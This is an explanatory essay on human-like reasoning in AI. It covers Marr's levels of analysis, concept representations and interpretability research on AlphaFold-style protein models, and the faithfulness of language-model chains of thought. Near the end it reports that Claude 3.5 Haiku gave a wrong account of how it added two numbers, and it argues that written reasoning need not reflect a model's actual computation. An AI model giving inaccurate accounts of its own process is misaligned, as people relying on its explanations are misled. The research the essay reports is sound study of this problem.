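# Should AI systems reason more like humans, and how far must their concepts overlap with ours?

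## What does it mean for a machine to reason like a human?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much of their working a person can follow. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each point in the prediction, but it doesn't give reasons. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write out steps of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A person can read these steps line by line, but they may not describe how the model reached its answer.

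People disagree about whether a machine must reason the way they do before they can explain its answers or rely on them, partly because "the way they do" can mean three things. A machine can behave like people, giving the same answers and making the same mistakes. It can go through the same steps. Or it can use the same concepts, sorting the world into the same groups. A machine may do any of these without the others.

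### Three ways to add 37 and 25

The usual way to distinguish such things comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that to fully understand any information-processing device, we need to describe it at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical material, such as neurons, transistors or, in one example Marr mentions, a children's construction set built to play tic-tac-toe.

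Marr's main example was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices because shoppers expect that the order of the items should make no difference to the bill and that returning an item should cancel its price. Rules like these define addition, whatever machine carries it out. Most registers work in decimal digits and carry when a column passes 9, as children learn to do at school. A child and such a register therefore match at Marr's top two levels, what is computed and how, and differ only in what they are made of.

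Other machines match the child less well. To add 37 and 25, a child adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 62. A general-purpose computer converts the numbers to binary, adds 100101 and 11001 column by column, and gets 111110, which is 62 again. Its steps are much like the child's, but its numerals are foreign. A third machine could keep the decimal numerals and skip the arithmetic, looking up the answer in a stored table of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. (The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of this sort for conversation in 1981, to show that the right outputs need not come from anything like thought.)

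A shopper could not tell from the bill which of these machines had added it up. The differences show when something breaks. A child who forgets to carry writes 52 instead of 62. A binary adder that loses its carries gives 60, and a table with one bad entry can be wrong by any amount, but only on that sum. Marr used the fact that different procedures tend to fail in very different ways when he and Tomaso Poggio concluded, mainly from evidence about human perception, that their first model of how the brain matches the images from two eyes was wrong.

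The three senses of "human-like" map only loosely onto Marr's three levels. Behaviour belongs roughly with the computational level. Steps and concepts both fall within the algorithmic level, because Marr put procedure and representation there. The binary adder and the lookup table show why it helps to separate steps from concepts. Hardly anyone in this debate asks for AI systems to resemble humans at the level of implementation.

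### Human-like and human-level

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level systems from human-like ones. A system is human-level when its results are as good as people's. It is human-like when its pattern of responses resembles theirs, including their errors, their uncertainty and the spread of answers across a population. A lookup table of small sums is at least human-level at that task, but almost nothing about it is human-like. A system that gets fewer sums right may be more human-like if it makes the same mistakes people do.

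The same system can reason like a human on one task and unlike one on another. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in written text. People who can count to 30 do not have this problem. Yet when researchers asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of related events, its estimates were inconsistent with one another in much the same way as people's estimates are.

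Likeness is also hard to measure, because the official answers on standard tests often differ from the answers people give. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine standard tests of social and commonsense reasoning and gave them to 117 people. On average, the participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On one test, which involves judging whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model with a perfect score on that test would disagree with the participants more often than it agreed with them.

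Ying and colleagues think similarity to humans is the right thing to measure for questions of this kind, where human judgment is the only standard of correctness. They make an exception for tasks such as protein structure prediction, where copying human errors could do harm. That exception seems right. Unaided people predict protein structures worse than AlphaFold does, so any case for a human-like structure predictor has to rest on its steps or its concepts rather than its answers.

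### Where a network keeps its concepts

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. The paper defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It counts as knowledge if it helps to solve a task, and as a unit if it carries nothing irrelevant. A concept groups cases together and can be reused on new ones, so someone who has the concept of a beak can pick out the beak on a bird they have never seen. Both people and machines can have concepts in this sense, including concepts that have no name.

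A neural network holds its concepts as numbers. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations, which may have thousands of entries. A representation is a pattern in those numbers that stands for something in the input or in the world. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three conditions for a pattern to stand for a property from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding. First, the pattern must carry information about the property. Second, because correlation alone is not enough, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent. If an experimenter inserts it when the input lacks the property, the network should tend to treat the input as having that property.

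Every choice of representation makes some information easier to see and other information harder to see. Marr pointed out that decimal notation makes powers of ten easy to spot and powers of two hard to spot, that binary does the reverse, and that Roman numerals make multiplication very difficult.

Networks often store a concept as a direction. If the activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, then a concept such as furriness, an example from Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, can be a line through that space. The further the point lies along the line, the more strongly the network represents the input as furry. In symbols, if *z* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, the score is the sum of their products, entry by entry:

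*v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ*

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the recent interest in this idea to a 2013 finding about the lists of numbers that language networks assign to words. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if a single direction represented the difference in gender. The pattern is common but not universal. The survey also lists language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others that place numbers on a spiral when they do two-digit addition.

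One of several tools researchers use to find these patterns is a probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen property off the activations. Lee and colleagues describe a case that shows how much the choice of property matters. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. When they probed it for which squares held black discs and which held white, the probes were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When they probed instead for which discs were "mine" and which "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The network did represent the board position, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than the black and white a spectator would use.

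*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) points out that a successful probe still shows only a correlation. Steering tests for causation by pushing the model's activations along a direction and observing how the output changes. Beckmann and Queloz describe the best-known case, in which researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and forced its activation to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

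Probes can find only the concepts someone thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, with only a few active at once, while keeping enough information to rebuild the original. People then look at which inputs activate each entry and try to name it, though some entries are hard to name. The method mainly assumes that concepts are directions and that only a few are present at a time. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simpler linear methods.

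### What humans know and what machines know

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures the relation between human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. She presented this picture in a 2022 talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) summarises the talk. In the later paper by Schut and colleagues, which Kim co-wrote, circle H holds humans' concepts and knowledge and the abilities these make possible, and circle M holds the same for machines. The paper puts the word "know" in quotation marks when it applies to both humans and machines.

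The picture has three regions:

- **H and M**, the overlap. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's representations, although the program had never seen a human game.
- **M only**. Kim's standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found it very strange, and AlphaGo won.
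- **H only**. Kim's own research suggests a small example. People shown just the three corners of a triangle see the whole figure, and her team found that image networks do so too, but only after they have learned to generalise. Until then the completed triangle belongs to people alone.

The diagram is useful shorthand, but it oversimplifies, partly because the overlap may contain fewer true matches than it appears to. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that most concepts that seem shared would turn out to differ on close inspection. Their example is a single unit in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which its discoverers called the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new name, since the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has mapped. They offer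 this as a premise and do not measure it.

The region marked "M only" also includes both concepts that people happen not to have and those they could never have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for those that matter to the machine's computation and that nobody could translate into human terms. We can't tell from Move 37 alone which kind it belongs to. H also depends on whose knowledge we count. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because centuries of play give a fair idea of what humans know about it. In most other subjects, the limits of human knowledge are less clear.

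### Explaining, interpreting and trusting

An explanation answers a "why" question. Interpreting a machine means using probes, steering and similar tools to get an explanation when the machine does not provide one. An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more than predicting the right outputs; the explanation's intermediate stages must also match what happens at each layer of the network. Legibility is a separate property. An explanation is legible if a competent person can follow and check it.

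Suppose that the lookup-table machine also prints a column sum under each answer, including the carried digits. The printout is legible, and a customer could use it to check the bill, but it is a false account of how the machine works, since no carrying took place. A machine is trustworthy for a given use if it deserves to be relied on for that use, so this one is trustworthy for sums in its range, provided that its table is right. Whether customers trust it is a fact about them, and the printout would probably increase their trust without making the table any more accurate.

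People can also have two kinds of grounds for believing a machine's output. One is its track record, or something known about how its makers trained it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare believing a machine on this basis to believing an oracle. The other is the content of an explanation, which a person can judge on its merits. The main positions differ on how strongly each ground supports belief.

On one view, AI systems must reason like humans. Sucholutsky and Griffiths make a milder claim, that machines whose representations match people's are better at communicating and cooperating with them. On another view, a tested record is enough, so a structure predictor doesn't have to explain its predictions if they keep matching the shapes measured in laboratories. Hewitt and colleagues would connect human and machine concepts through translation and teaching, with new words for concepts that only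 one side has and lessons like those in which Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's ideas to four chess grandmasters.

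## How does AlphaFold reach its answers, and are its concepts foreign to us?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Many proteins have several hundred residues. In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen showed that, under the right conditions, the order of the residues is enough to determine the shape. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts how researchers then spent decades trying to predict the shape from that order. In 2020, at the CASP14 contest, AlphaFold 2 did this far more accurately than any earlier program had. Teams in the contest predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released.

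### From a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold 2 uses both the protein's own sequence and an alignment, a set of sequences from related proteins lined up so that corresponding residues share a column. The alignment helps because when two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Their columns therefore vary together, even when the residues sit far apart in the chain. Biologists were using this signal to predict protein structures before AlphaFold existed.

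The network turns the alignment into two representations. One holds numbers for each residue in each aligned sequence. The other is a square table in which each cell holds a list of numbers for one pair of residues, so a protein with 100 residues gets 10,000 cells. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) describes how a stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, refines both. Each block passes information between the two representations. It also updates the cell for residues A and B using the cells for A and C and for C and B. This suits geometry because any three residues form a triangle, so two of the distances limit the third.

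A structure module then converts the result into coordinates. AlphaFold 2 feeds the predicted structure back in as an extra input and runs the network again. Three such rounds are enough for most well-folded proteins. In training, DeepMind adjusted the network's 93 million weights until its predictions came close to structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory results.

The confidence score comes from a small extra network. To train it, DeepMind compared each prediction with the laboratory structure, calculated the share of distances between nearby atoms that the prediction reproduced to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averaged the four shares. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that the extra network learned to predict this average from the residue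 representation. It can therefore estimate the accuracy of a prediction that nobody has checked. DeepMind counts 90 or more out of 100 as very high confidence and anything below 50 as very low. The score gives users some idea of which parts of a predicted shape to rely on.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor that handles proteins together with DNA, RNA, ions and ligands, the small molecules (including most drugs) that bind to proteins. AlphaFold 3 relies less on evolutionary information. It replaces the Evoformer with a simpler stack, the Pairformer, and leaves only four blocks to process the alignment, according to *Analysing protein complexes in plant science*. The last step now generates coordinates by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators: it starts with atoms in random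 positions and removes the noise step by step. Researchers call AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, such as Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, co-folding models because they predict the protein and its ligand together.

### A final shape is not a folding process

A real protein passes through partly folded stages before it reaches its final shape. The order of AlphaFold 2's blocks and rounds is only the order of a computation, and DeepMind trained the network on finished shapes. The network also doesn't derive those shapes from a compact theory of folding. Such a theory would cover how fast a chain folds, which stages it passes through and why it sometimes misfolds, and a list of coordinates includes none of this information.

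Two studies cast doubt on whether AlphaFold learned something about folding as a by-product. Carlos Outeiral and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it was not learning the physics of folding. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues raised a related doubt using proteins that can switch between two folds. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026), they generated about 300,000 structures for 92 such proteins whose alternative folds were in AlphaFold's training data. They succeeded for 35% of these proteins, and for one in seven outside the training data. Some predictions contradicted strong evolutionary signals in the alignment, which suggests that the network was relying on memorised structures.

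Mehta's results are more favourable. He slightly blurred and weakened AlphaFold 2's own weights in more and more blocks and tracked how the predicted structure broke down. In ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, the contacts between residues broke in the order of stability that decades of experiments had established. Random noise of the same size produced only broken chains. The method did less well on harder cases. It failed to recover the second fold of KaiB, a protein that switches between two, and for α-synuclein, which has no fixed shape, AlphaFold 2's five separately trained versions gave five different answers. Mehta also makes no claim about the timing or rates of real folding. AlphaFold 2's weights seem to hold some information about which contacts are strong, at least for one easy protein, but this falls well short of an account of how proteins fold.

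### Turning a helix into a hairpin

The most direct study of how such networks reach an answer is *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), which examines three open-source relatives of AlphaFold. OpenFold reproduces AlphaFold 2, Boltz-1 follows AlphaFold 3's design, and ESMFold works without an alignment. ESMFold gets its evolutionary information from a protein language model, a network that learned to fill in hidden residues in a vast collection of sequences. All three models pass a residue representation and a pair table through a long stack of blocks, which Lu and colleagues call the folding trunk.

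Lu and colleagues focused on two of the simplest shapes in proteins. An alpha helix is a coil. A beta hairpin is two strands that run side by side in opposite directions, joined by a short loop. To find where in the network the choice between these shapes is determined, they used a method called activation patching. They ran a donor protein with a hairpin through the network and saved the representations for that stretch. Then they ran a target protein with helices in the corresponding place and overwrote its representations there with the donor's. If the network then predicted a hairpin in the target, the donor's representations must have carried the relevant information. They also did the reverse, patching representations of helices into proteins with hairpins.

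Lu and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, using 200 target proteins and ten donors for each motif. When they replaced both representations in all 48 blocks, the donor's motif appeared in about 40% of cases. In ESMFold, this worked better than pasting the donor's amino-acid letters into the target's sequence.

They then repeated the roughly 4,000 successful transplants, this time transplanting only one representation in a single block. Residue representations worked in the first eight blocks, with a success rate that started at about 40% in the first block and then fell sharply. In ESMFold and OpenFold, pair tables started to work around block 25 and peaked near block 35. In Boltz-1 they worked across nearly the whole stack, probably because its later blocks never write from the residues back into the table. Information evidently moves from the residues to the table early on. When Lu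 and colleagues cut that connection in roughly the first ten blocks, an early transplant no longer shifted the table towards the donor.

They next asked what this information was. An obvious candidate was electric charge, because opposite charges on facing strands help to hold a hairpin together. Lu and colleagues averaged the representations of the positively charged amino acids, did the same for the negatively charged ones, and took the difference as a direction:

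*v = (s̄₊ − s̄₋) / ‖s̄₊ − s̄₋‖*

Here *s̄₊* and *s̄₋* are the two averages, and dividing by the length of their difference gives *v* a length of one. Adding a multiple of *v* to the network's representation of a residue makes that representation "more positive", and subtracting it makes it "more negative". Lu and colleagues shifted one helix of a pair in the positive direction and its neighbour in the negative direction, without changing the amino-acid sequence. In all three models, this turned some of the helices into hairpins, mainly when they intervened in the early blocks.

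A large enough disturbance might rearrange a protein regardless of what the disturbance represented, so the controls matter. In ESMFold, giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 Å further apart, roughly twice the normal distance between facing residues. Opposite charges on helices drew them together. On small test proteins, larger disturbances moved the strands further in all three models, smoothly and in the direction that physics predicts. This pattern would be hard to get by accident, and it meets the previous section's causal test for a representation.

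For the later blocks, Lu and colleagues trained a probe to read the distance between two residues straight from their cell in the table:

*d = w · z + b*

where *z* is the list of numbers in the cell, and *w* and *b* are fitted to known structures. In the first block the probe did badly. By the late blocks its R², the share of the variation in distances that it accounts for, had reached about 0.9 in all three models. Moving cells along *w*, so that facing residues seemed only 5.5 Å apart, again produced hairpins, this time mostly in the middle and late blocks.

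The distance result is less surprising than the charge result. The structure module needs geometric information, and the networks' designers built the pair table to hold relations between residues. ESMFold's training also included extra penalties based on readings taken directly from the trunk. The exact figure seems to depend on the proteins, since Bohan Liu and colleagues later got an R² of 0.67 from ESMFold's last block with a similar probe. But they also found nearly as much distance information in the middle of the trunk, where no part of the training reads it directly.

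Lu and colleagues also moved representations between models. They fitted a rotation and rescaling to matching pairs of residues, after which one network's table predicted another's well, with an R² of about 0.9 between OpenFold and ESMFold and 0.75 between Boltz-1 and ESMFold. The converted tables could also transfer a motif, though less often than ESMFold's own. Late transplants into ESMFold produced the donor's motif up to 22% of the time when the table came from ESMFold itself, about 15% when it came from OpenFold and 10% when it came from Boltz-1. Networks with different inputs and designs seem to arrive at similar internal tables, although all three share ancestry in AlphaFold and learned largely from the same archive.

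Helices and hairpins are local shapes, and the stretches in these experiments were at most 25 residues long, so the results may not apply to contacts between distant parts of a large protein. The altered structures also had low confidence scores, and some had colliding atoms or broken chains. Lu and colleagues used another program to search for sequences that would fold into these structures, but found none that worked.

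### Putting names to thousands of features

Lu and colleagues looked for charge and distance because they expected to find them. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, searched for features without choosing concepts in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residue representation and the pair table in five of ESMFold's 48 blocks. A language model then examined the residues or pairs that most strongly activated each feature and wrote a short label for it. This produced 8,567 labelled features.

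The labels divide much as Lu and colleagues' two stages do. Excluding categories that could count either way, 91% of the features in the pair table were geometric, such as contacts between residues, pairing between strands, or the regular spacing of a helix. In the residue representation, 57% were geometric, and many of the others detected a particular amino acid, such as leucine. Because the two sets of features had been labelled with different prompts, Liu and colleagues swapped the prompts and labelled them again. The pair labels stayed geometric, and the residue labels became less so.

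They also measured what the trunk adds to the language model that feeds it. A probe using only the language model's features could tell a touching pair of residues from a non-touching pair 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the trunk's features raised this to 95%. The trunk added nothing to predictions of whether a residue is buried inside the protein. ESMFold's trunk therefore seems to get most of its information about single residues from the language model and to compute how they fit together in space.

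An automatic labeller can give almost anything a plausible name, but these labels passed a test. Features labelled as strands were better at predicting which strands pair up than which residues touch within a helix, and features labelled as helices showed the reverse. Both groups did better than random sets of features of the same size.

Liu and colleagues then traced which early features contribute to which later ones, and checked each link against known biochemistry. About 73% of the links passed. One supported link runs from a feature for leucine to a feature for residues that are far apart in the chain but close in space, which fits, because leucine tends to be buried and buried residues are often in contact. Of the links that failed, one runs from a feature for contacts within a helix to a feature for valine, an amino acid that disfavours helices, and another runs from glycine and histidine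 to disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form. Links from geometry back to single residues failed most often, 37% of the time, compared with 25% for links in the other direction.

The 73% is a rough estimate because it comes from a fixed set of keyword rules, not from a biochemist judging each link. The rules are generous enough that a link from leucine passes if the other label contains "buri", "pack", "core", "helix", "long-range" or a couple of other strings. Liu and colleagues don't report how often randomly paired labels would pass. The rules are also too strict in places. For example, they don't connect a local turn with a long-range contact, although a turn could well help to bring distant parts of a chain together. The links also vary in strength. When Liu and colleagues removed the earlier feature of a link between residue features, the later one changed 1.42 times as much as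 it did after a matched disturbance, and the effect was larger than in that control in 62% of cases.

Some links in the unsupported quarter may reflect biochemistry that nobody has described yet, but others probably come from poor labels, gaps in the rules, or patterns in the training data that have no physical basis. The study can't separate these possibilities, so the unsupported quarter shouldn't be treated as the alien part of ESMFold.

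### Ligands that should no longer fit

We might expect a network that represents and uses charge and distance to make predictions consistent with the physics of both. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested this by giving four co-folding models problems whose answers are obvious from physics. Its main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues in CDK2's binding pocket help hold it in place.

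Masters and colleagues replaced all 11 residues that touch the ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with bulky phenylalanine, which fills the pocket, and finally with residues as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity. In a separate test, they left the protein unchanged and gave the ligand a positive charge. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how likely the ligand was to stay bound.

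| Change | Chance of staying bound in simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All place the ATP in its pocket |
| Side chains removed | 42% | All keep it there |
| Pocket filled | 0% | Two keep it fully inside; two shift it but stay near the pocket |
| Properties reversed | 0% | All keep it in the original site |
| Ligand charge changed to +3 | 0% | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shift it partly; the others barely move it |

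Stripping the pocket is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulations suggest that ATP would often stay bound anyway. The results for the filled and reversed pockets are much stronger evidence. Several of those predictions had ligand and protein atoms overlapping, which is physically impossible.

CDK2 was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that wasn't, the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor. Three of the four models still put the ligand in nearly the same place after every change. They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard test set. Where its confidence was above 80, it placed the ligand correctly in 78% of the unaltered complexes. After the changes, which should usually have dislodged the ligand, it still put the ligand in its original position in 42 to 52% of them.

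These results and those of Lu and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict and both teams tested Boltz-1. Lu and colleagues changed the representation of charge inside the network, in the early blocks. Masters and colleagues changed the input, and as they point out, a protein with 11 altered residues still has the same relatives. The database search probably returns the same alignment and the same similar structures, so most of what the network receives still indicates a normal pocket. The models may well have learned something about charge, but the protein's resemblance to familiar ones may outweigh it. Boltz-1 and AlphaFold 3 did eventually move the ligand when its charge was extreme enough.

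### How much is memory?

A model that has memorised its answers should do worse on unfamiliar problems. To test this, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 protein–ligand complexes that became public after the models' training data ended. For each one, they found the most similar complex in the training data, counting two complexes as similar only if similar ligands sat in similar positions in similar pockets. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix all became steadily less accurate as this similarity fell.

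The unfamiliar complexes don't seem to have been inherently harder. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional physics-based docking program the correct shape of the protein, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases. They also tried a crude method that copies the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusts it slightly. On familiar cases, this method placed the ligand within 2 Å, the usual standard for success, almost as often as AlphaFold 3 did.

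Standard benchmarks can hide the problem. AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands correctly on a widely used test called PoseBusters, where the previous best method managed 38%. But Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of the complexes in that test closely resemble something in the training data. More data of the same kind may not fix this. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more structures than Boltz-1 but did not generalise noticeably better. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, the chemist Pat Walters describes the same decline in two newer models, OpenFold3 and PEARL, even though PEARL's makers added physics-based synthetic data.

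A large test on new drug candidates had more encouraging results. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) used unpublished laboratory structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, a part of the virus that causes COVID-19. For the 489 with good enough data, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their true position, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. A conventional docking program using a single fixed structure of the protein placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate on ligands unlike any in its training data as on the others.

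This contradicts Škrinjar and colleagues less than it appears to. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemistry, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues also considered the pocket and the ligand's position in it. All the Mac1 ligands bind to one site on one protein, and up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 molecules were in public databases before the models' training cutoff. The models may have been predicting how new molecules bind in a pocket that appeared many times in their training data. That would still be useful to a drug company, which typically tests hundreds of variants against the same target.

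The models did badly when the protein itself had to move. In 20 of the Mac1 structures, a loop swings open by about 8 Å to make room for the ligand, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. In another 19, part of the backbone near the ligand flips. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these flips correctly, but also predicted eight that did not happen. Kim and colleagues say this supports the view that the models have learned particular patterns of interaction instead of the underlying physics.

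AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes accurately even when the archive contains no similar structure, so none of this shows that AlphaFold is a lookup table. Škrinjar and colleagues, who contrast this record with the ligand results, credit the evolutionary information from billions of sequenced proteins, which has no counterpart for ligands. A single model may both generalise and lean on its training structures. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, sampled the range of shapes that Boltz-2 can produce and found physically realistic movements, but with a bias towards shapes close to the crystal structures it was trained on.

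### How alien are AlphaFold's concepts?

No study has yet shown that a structure predictor has an alien concept in the strict sense, one that nobody could translate into human terms. Charge, distance, contact and strand pairing are all textbook biology. A biochemist would recognise each part of Lu and colleagues' account of how a hairpin forms, and in that account opposite charges attract, as they do in real proteins.

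However, these methods favour familiar concepts. Lu and colleagues tested ideas they already had, and Liu and colleagues' labeller had to describe each feature in ordinary biological vocabulary. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) searched Boltz-2 for features that match the annotations in UniProt, a large protein database. In one layer they found a good match for 29% of the annotated concepts, or 53% by a looser standard. These figures measure how many human concepts have a counterpart in the network. To say how much of the network is foreign, we would instead need to know how many of its 16,384 features have a counterpart among human concepts.

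We can also recognise individual features in these networks without understanding how they combine to produce a prediction. Liu and colleagues found that removing any single feature barely changed ESMFold's predicted structure, so the answer depends on a great many features at once. No person could follow thousands of them through 48 blocks, and even a complete list of the links between them would not be a theory of folding. In the terms of the previous section, these networks share some of our concepts but don't go through steps that a person could. A later section discusses whether their predictions can still count as knowledge.

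All of this evidence also comes from fairly easy cases. The experiments that changed a network's internal features used AlphaFold's open-source relatives and mostly short, simple motifs, and only Mehta worked with AlphaFold 2's own weights. The best candidates for foreign concepts may involve ligands, which are less explored. In each of two layers of Boltz-2, Migliorini and colleagues picked out the ten features that best predicted the model's estimate of how tightly a ligand binds. Most respond to the ligand and not the protein, and the team could not name them because databases contain very few labels for the parts of ligands. They could represent ordinary chemistry that nobody has labelled yet.

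## Do language models that reason in words think the way people do?

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. On a maths problem, it may try a method, find a mistake, go back and check the result, all in ordinary sentences. AlphaFold returns only coordinates, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out how it got them. A reasoning model's text looks like a record of how it reached its answer, but the usual training doesn't guarantee that it is one.

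### How a model learns to reason in writing

Training starts with an ordinary language model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. The text includes textbooks, worked solutions and forum posts in which people work through problems. The next stage, reinforcement learning, uses problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and a program scores each attempt, for example 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

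DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025, learned by a version of this method that compares the attempts at a problem with one another. If *rᵢ* is the reward for attempt *i*, its score is

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)*

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token in a correct attempt more likely, including tokens that didn't help produce the answer. DeepSeek added rewards for using the right format and for keeping to one language, but no reward depended on whether the text described the model's computation.

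A language model's written reasoning looks human because reinforcement learning starts from a model that already writes like people. Writing also helps the model compute. Its fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute before each token, but it can write down an intermediate result and then use it as input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 13 cm, then adds the three lengths. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to people thinking out loud, where each spoken step feeds back into the reasoning.

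Much of the computation a language model does between one token and the next does not appear in its text. Barez and colleagues explain that a network works on many things in parallel, while a sentence can follow only one of them. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise the 8 times table and calculate, all at once, and then write out a single division. Networks also often have several routes to the same answer, so if a researcher deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a written explanation of why √144 is 12, the model may still answer 12.

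### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a stand-in for the model with 30 million features in place of its neurons. People can name many of these features, as they can with a sparse autoencoder's. The team then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They checked such traces by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

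When Claude adds 36 and 59, it works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately, at the same time. For the size, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. For the last digit, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Claude never carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens.

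Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude's description of its method was wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe the method taught in school. It learned to add through adjustments to its weights that improved its predictions.

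Claude shares some concepts with the child in the first section but takes different steps. Like the child, it uses decimal digits and has memorised the sums of single digits. Its feature for 6 plus 9 is a concept in this report's sense because Claude reuses it in quite different settings. For example, the feature is active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a *Polymer* volume is its number plus 1959, so the answer is 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998.

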